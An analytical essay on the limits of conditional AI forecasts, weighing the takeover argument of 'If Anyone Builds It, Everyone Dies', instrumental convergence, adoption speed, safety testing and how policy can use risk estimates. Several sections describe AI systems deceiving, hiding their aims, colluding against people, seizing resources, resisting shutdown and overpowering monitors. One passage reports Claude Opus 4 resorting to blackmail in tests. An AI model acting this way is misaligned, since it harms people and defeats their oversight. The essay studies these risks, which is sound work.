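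Before the year 2000, programmers warned that computers which stored years as two digits would fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Critics pointed out that some countries, such as Italy, had done much less and also had few failures. Comparing countries is a good way to test whether the repairs prevented failures, but this comparison is inconclusive because the countries that did less may have depended less on old systems and could use software that others had already repaired.

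Forecasters can make such comparisons easier by publishing their assumptions. If someone predicts a dangerous AI system by 2029 "provided that no leading developer pauses for more than three months", and several developers pause for a year, readers can see that the condition failed and needn't count the forecast as wrong. They can also change that one assumption and work out how far the date should move, as the AI Futures Project did for Anthropic's delay. The forecaster has to state a specific condition beforehand. People always take some action, so "unless people act" would excuse almost any failed warning.

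## Which conditional predictions about advanced AI survive these limits?

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a book whose title is a conditional prediction, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means superintelligence. Kraus (2025) quotes the full claim in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The claim applies to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI.

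Yudkowsky and Soares give no date, so they don't have to forecast how fast AI will improve. They don't have to forecast discoveries either, because if researchers find much better methods before anyone builds a superintelligence, the condition fails and the prediction is never tested. But they do need something that connects the condition to the outcome about as reliably as a law would.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

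Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smarter AI's actions are harder to predict, but that it is easier to predict that the AI will get what it is aiming for. Their example, in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* on the book's website, is the chess program Stockfish. Anyone who could predict Stockfish's moves would have to play at least as well as it does, but a beginner can predict that it will win. In the book, they compare this to an ice cube in warm water. Nobody can calculate the path of each molecule, but "we know where almost all paths lead" (quoted in Quirk, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*).

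This is an endpoint prediction, so it needs a reason why different paths would converge. In chess, feedback provides that reason, because Stockfish evaluates the board after every move and corrects its plan, much as a controller can steer a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. Chaos is therefore a weak objection to the argument. But the prediction about Stockfish also relies on a known goal, a closed game and a measured gap in skill.

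We know Stockfish's goal because its programmers built it to win at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will know a superintelligence's goals, because developers train AI systems instead of writing their goals by hand. The comparison with Stockfish therefore supports only the prediction that a superintelligence will achieve its goals, whatever they are. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument to show that this would kill everyone.

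Chess is a closed game with 64 squares, fixed rules and two players who start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had to play without its queen and rooks, a decent club player would usually beat it. An AI system that turned against people would start without an army or factories of its own, and Kraus points out that intelligence is not the same as power. Developers could guard the system's parameters, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI models could read its messages for signs of a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer the other AI systems either, so those systems might cooperate with each other against humanity. Unlike chess, the world is open, so a superintelligence could also find moves that nobody has thought of, such as new weapons.

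The gap in skill is measurable in chess. If two players' ratings differ by D points, the stronger one's expected score per game, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

An Elo gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 91 percent, and a gap of 800 gives 99 percent. Results from a huge number of games support these figures, but no such record exists for contests between AI and humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume a large gap, since their prediction is about a superintelligence, which is by definition far more capable than people. They add that it could think thousands of times faster than people and copy itself within minutes, and they compare the conflict to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus doubts that a moderately superhuman system could quickly invent technology that would give it such an advantage. The prediction that the AI would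 win seems sound if the gap is large enough, but nobody knows how large it would need to be.

### Are most goals bad for people?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that almost any goal a superintelligence might have would be bad for people, so they needn't know which goal it will have. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it needed people, it would probably clone the most symmetrical ones and keep them alive with as few resources as possible, as factory farms do with hens. They conclude that people will flourish only if the AI cares about them in particular.

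*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of this reasoning. The goals that would let humanity survive are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so without a good reason to think that training selects them, we should expect it to produce a different one.

One difficulty is that the share of possible goals that are friendly depends on how the goals are measured. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. The chance that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 cm is one half if all lengths are equally likely, but one eighth if all volumes are. Goals have no agreed measure. Defenders of the counting argument answer that almost any measure gives friendly goals a tiny share unless someone builds in information that favours them. That seems right, but developers use training to build in such information, and counting goals can't show how well training works.

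Critics also point out that the same counting argument would wrongly imply that trained neural networks are useless on new examples. A large network could fit its training examples in vastly more ways that fail on new examples than in ways that succeed.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but one closely related to the right goal. The agent made this mistake much less often when the team moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

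Collier, in *More Was Possible*, argues that today's models are less alien than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book, because the models learn from human writing. When chatbots flatter people into dependence, for example, they do so for the familiar reason that flattery keeps users coming back. Kraus adds that Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced a taste for ice cream. But evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes.

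In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such hopes by arguing that an AI that behaves well 95 percent of the time is not 95 percent good, because its reasons for behaving well may disappear once it has far more options. An AI with every human value except a love of novelty might repeat the same perfect day forever. One that wanted to preserve humanity might also want to change it, as people who love nature might want to remove its parasites.

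These examples show that a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous in a system powerful enough to achieve it exactly. They don't show how often current methods would produce such a system, so "everyone" is easier to defend than the certainty of "dies". A sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* would add "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees.

*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can be more than 90 percent confident that a race to superintelligence would end well, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answers that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't argue for a 10 percent chance. He is right, but a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would still be an excellent reason not to race.

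The world may also change before anyone meets the condition. In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, yet its developers do no real safety testing and no government regulates it. Kraus finds this implausible, because job losses, scams and other visible harms could alarm the public and lead to regulation first. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. The story may overstate how passive developers and governments would be, but even active ones might not take good enough precautions.

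### Will agents with different goals want the same things?

Part of the argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous rests on a broader claim called instrumental convergence. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off.

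A simple calculation shows which goals this applies to. Suppose an agent can seize extra resources, but there is a chance q that people catch it and shut it down, in which case it achieves nothing. If its goal is open-ended and the resources would let it achieve k times as much, seizing them is worthwhile when

(1 − q) k > 1.

With k = 1,000, the gamble is worth taking even if q is 99 percent. Suppose instead that the agent's only goal is to finish one task, and it already has a 98 percent chance of success. Extra resources can raise that to 100 percent at most, so it should seize them only if q is below 2 percent.

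AI Impacts makes the same exception in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, for agents that are easily satisfied or care only about the near future. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares easily satisfied goals to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, but most people would steal if they couldn't eat any other way. Developers could therefore make some unintended goals safer by satisfying them.

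Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged Omohundro's argument much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. They also observed that stating a prediction's hidden assumptions usually makes it weaker but more likely to be true. Omohundro's prediction holds up well in a weaker form, which says that agents with open-ended goals will seek resources and protect themselves when they expect to get away with it.

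It is harder to tell whether an AI system has such goals. When Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests, it may only have been imitating characters in its training text. If it was instead reasoning from an open-ended goal, more capable systems would have a stronger incentive to act this way, because they would be more likely to succeed. Tests on weak systems may not show this, because those systems have little to gain from trying.

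### Will AI spread slowly enough?

In their more reassuring 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

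This prediction holds only while people remain the bottleneck. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt an AI system, one for the technical work and nine for training staff, changing procedures and satisfying regulators. If AI made the technical work instant, adoption would still take nine years. If AI could also do two-thirds of the remaining work instantly, adoption would take three. Electricity couldn't help managers reorganise their factories, so we can't use the history of electrification to predict how long adoption takes when the technology does part of that work.

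By contrast, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that if AI rapidly speeds up research, the world will face major decisions far faster than its institutions can handle, with no time for slow trial and error. The growth in METR's time horizons doesn't settle the dispute, because time horizons measure what AI can do, not how far organisations have changed to use it.

Slow adoption also protects people only from dangers that depend on wide use. A dangerous system could cause harm from inside the company that built it. And if governments believe they have decades to adapt, they may put it off, which would make society less likely to adapt in time.

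### Will a safe system stay safe?

Developers often rely on another reassuring conditional, that a system which passes its safety tests will stay safe as it becomes more capable. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that it passes n independent tests without a failure. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

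After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. A million uses could still produce up to 1,000 failures. The 0.1 percent bound also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet, and a more capable system will meet situations that a weaker one could not.

Kraus writes that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI weak enough to test safely operates under "a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus objects that they don't explain why the two regimes should differ so sharply. If AI improves gradually, developers could use each generation to help make the next one safe. Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty depends on a sudden jump in ability, though Yudkowsky denies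 this.

Gradual progress gives developers several chances only if each failure is visible and does limited damage. They can learn from a system that openly misbehaves at a moderate level of ability, but not from one that hides its aims until it can succeed. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a problem that remains even with systems that hide nothing, because their good motives have to carry over to unfamiliar situations the first time a failure would be catastrophic. Testing systems of several sizes helps, but no test can include that first high-stakes situation.

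The table compares the four predictions.

| Condition | Prediction | What must stay constant | Main threat to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence with present methods | Everyone dies | The methods, the kind of goals they produce, and defences too weak to stop it | New discoveries and reactions to warnings |
| AI agents have many different goals | Most seek resources and protect themselves | Goals are open-ended, and extra resources are worth the risk | Change of scale |
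| AI spreads as earlier technologies did | Institutions adapt in time | People remain the bottleneck | Change of scale, and complacency caused by the forecast |
| A system passes its safety tests | It stays safe when more capable | Its reasons for behaving well, and the kinds of situation it meets | Change of scale |

The last column omits chaos because none of these predictions describes an exact sequence of events. Chaos would be a serious problem for anyone who treated the story of Sable, with its stolen parameters and engineered plague, as a step-by-step forecast.

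### Seeing a pause is not the same as causing one

Even an accurate conditional forecast can be a bad guide to action. It gives P(Y | X), the probability of Y in the cases where X happens. This can be quite different from the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as P(Y | do(X)).

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI is very dangerous now, and that governments would order a pause 80 percent of the time if it is and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. Suppose also that a pause lowers the risk of a serious accident in both cases.

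| | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous (20%) | 30% | 50% |
| AI is not very dangerous (80%) | 1% | 2% |

Governments then pause in 20 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05), and AI is very dangerous in 80 percent of those. The conditional probabilities are

P(accident | pause) = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 1% = 24.2%

P(accident | no pause) = 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.4%.

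Accidents are more than five times as common after a pause, because governments mostly pause when things look bad. To find the effect of a pause, we have to keep the chance of danger at 20 percent whatever the government does:

P(accident | do(pause)) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%

P(accident | do(no pause)) = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%.

The pause cuts the risk by about two-fifths.

Some prediction markets sell conditional contracts, which refund the buyer if X doesn't happen and otherwise pay out if Y does. Their prices estimate P(Y | X). A politician who mistook those prices for the effects of a pause would reject a pause that works. One remedy is to make a known share of the decisions at random and bet only on those, because a random decision doesn't depend on the danger. This suits decisions that companies make often, but hardly a worldwide pause. Another remedy is to forecast each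 row of the table separately and average the forecasts with the 20 and 80 percent weights, but this works only if forecasters know what influences both the decision and the outcome. Markets on human extinction are also limited because nobody could collect winnings from a correct bet that it will happen.

The distinction also affects how to read the book's title. If reckless companies are the most likely to build a superintelligence first, disaster is more likely given that someone builds one than it would be if a careful company built it. Yudkowsky and Soares mean that building a superintelligence with present methods would cause disaster whoever built it, and a bet on the conditional alone couldn't test that causal claim.

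An estimate of the risk of a disaster can mislead people if it already assumes that they will act to prevent it. A reader's comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of an asteroid. The risk looks lower if people would probably deflect the asteroid, but they still need to prepare. Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the risk without any deflection. AI has no such baseline, since companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Forecasters can still compare two or three specific AI policies if they estimate the effect of each one, so the commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities of AI disaster are useless.

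### What happens to forecasts over 25 years?

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few famous successes or failures, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and successful secessions. By 2022 the team could score all the forecasts.

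The table gives average squared errors (Brier scores), so lower is better. The "base rate" columns show the score from giving every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this is a demanding comparison.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
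|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, partly because more changes happened over longer periods. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate adjusts for this. On borders, their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was still only about half the base rate's at 25 years. On average, they had given a 72 percent chance to the countries that went nuclear within that time and 9 percent to those that didn't.

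This is real skill, and it is evidence that long-range political forecasting is possible, but the evidence is thin. Tetlock and colleagues had only four nuclear specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear results depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The team also deliberately chose to ask about things that change slowly. Fewer than a quarter of the borders they asked about changed in 25 years, whereas the time horizons of AI models have been doubling every few months.

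Rare catastrophes are harder still to learn from. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the others put it at 13 percent. No war happened, so the specialists scored better. A single war would have reversed the ranking, with errors of 0.85 for the specialists and 0.73 for the others. Nobody can tell from one outcome whether the specialists understood the risk better or were lucky.

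### Do these limits prove too much?

Chaos, changes of scale and future discoveries each affect only certain predictions, so they don't rule out pension plans or climate policy. The nuclear specialists could predict 25 years ahead on one subject because they knew which countries had both the means and the motive to build a bomb. A critic who uses one of these limits against a prediction about AI has to show which of the prediction's assumptions it undermines.

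Unpredictability weakens confident reassurances as much as confident predictions of disaster, as defenders of *AI 2027* pointed out and as Kraus reminds the book's critics. But ignorance doesn't make disaster and safety equally likely, and it doesn't support any particular probability for either.

Forecasters have not agreed on a conditional prediction about advanced AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent forecasting record, gave 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either group's estimates.

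### Should policy use the numbers?

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from many similar crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid from small impacts and physics. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar cases and no reliable theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend in deaths caused by today's AI would probably imply a very low risk, but it would describe today's technology, not the future systems people fear.

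A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates for very unlikely events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but such events are so rare that the two would get almost the same scores. They calculate that telling the two forecasters apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with Brier scores.

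Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify the risk estimate behind the restriction, because a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on guesses. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. But they also predict that restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on their blog, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if the future is so uncertain. He thought policies should also be worthwhile if the risk turns out to be high.

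Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes replacing the single probability with two numbers. Belief measures the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is one minus the evidence that it won't. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the belief that it will land on the star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. The difference reflects ignorance about the three unseen sides. An expert who puts the risk at 25 percent might have strong evidence for that figure or almost none, and policymakers should know which. People who want proof before restricting AI look mainly at belief, while those who want precaution look mainly at plausibility, so the two numbers clarify their disagreement but don't settle it.

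Governments may not need a precise probability. Let p be the risk, L the loss if the disaster happens, C the cost of a policy and e the fraction by which the policy reduces the risk. The policy is worthwhile if

p e L > C.

If the loss is 10,000 times the policy's cost and the policy cuts the risk by a tenth, the policy is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.1 percent. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster should then both support it, even though their estimates of p differ eightfold.

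Uncertainty about the risk justifies neither doing nothing nor taking every precaution. A policy that raises the risk by a tenth does more harm when the risk is higher, so people with high and low estimates of the risk should both oppose it. A ban, for example, might slow down a dangerous race, or it might move the work to less careful developers. Evidence about a policy's effects can therefore be more useful to a government than a better estimate of the risk, and smaller trials can sometimes provide that evidence.
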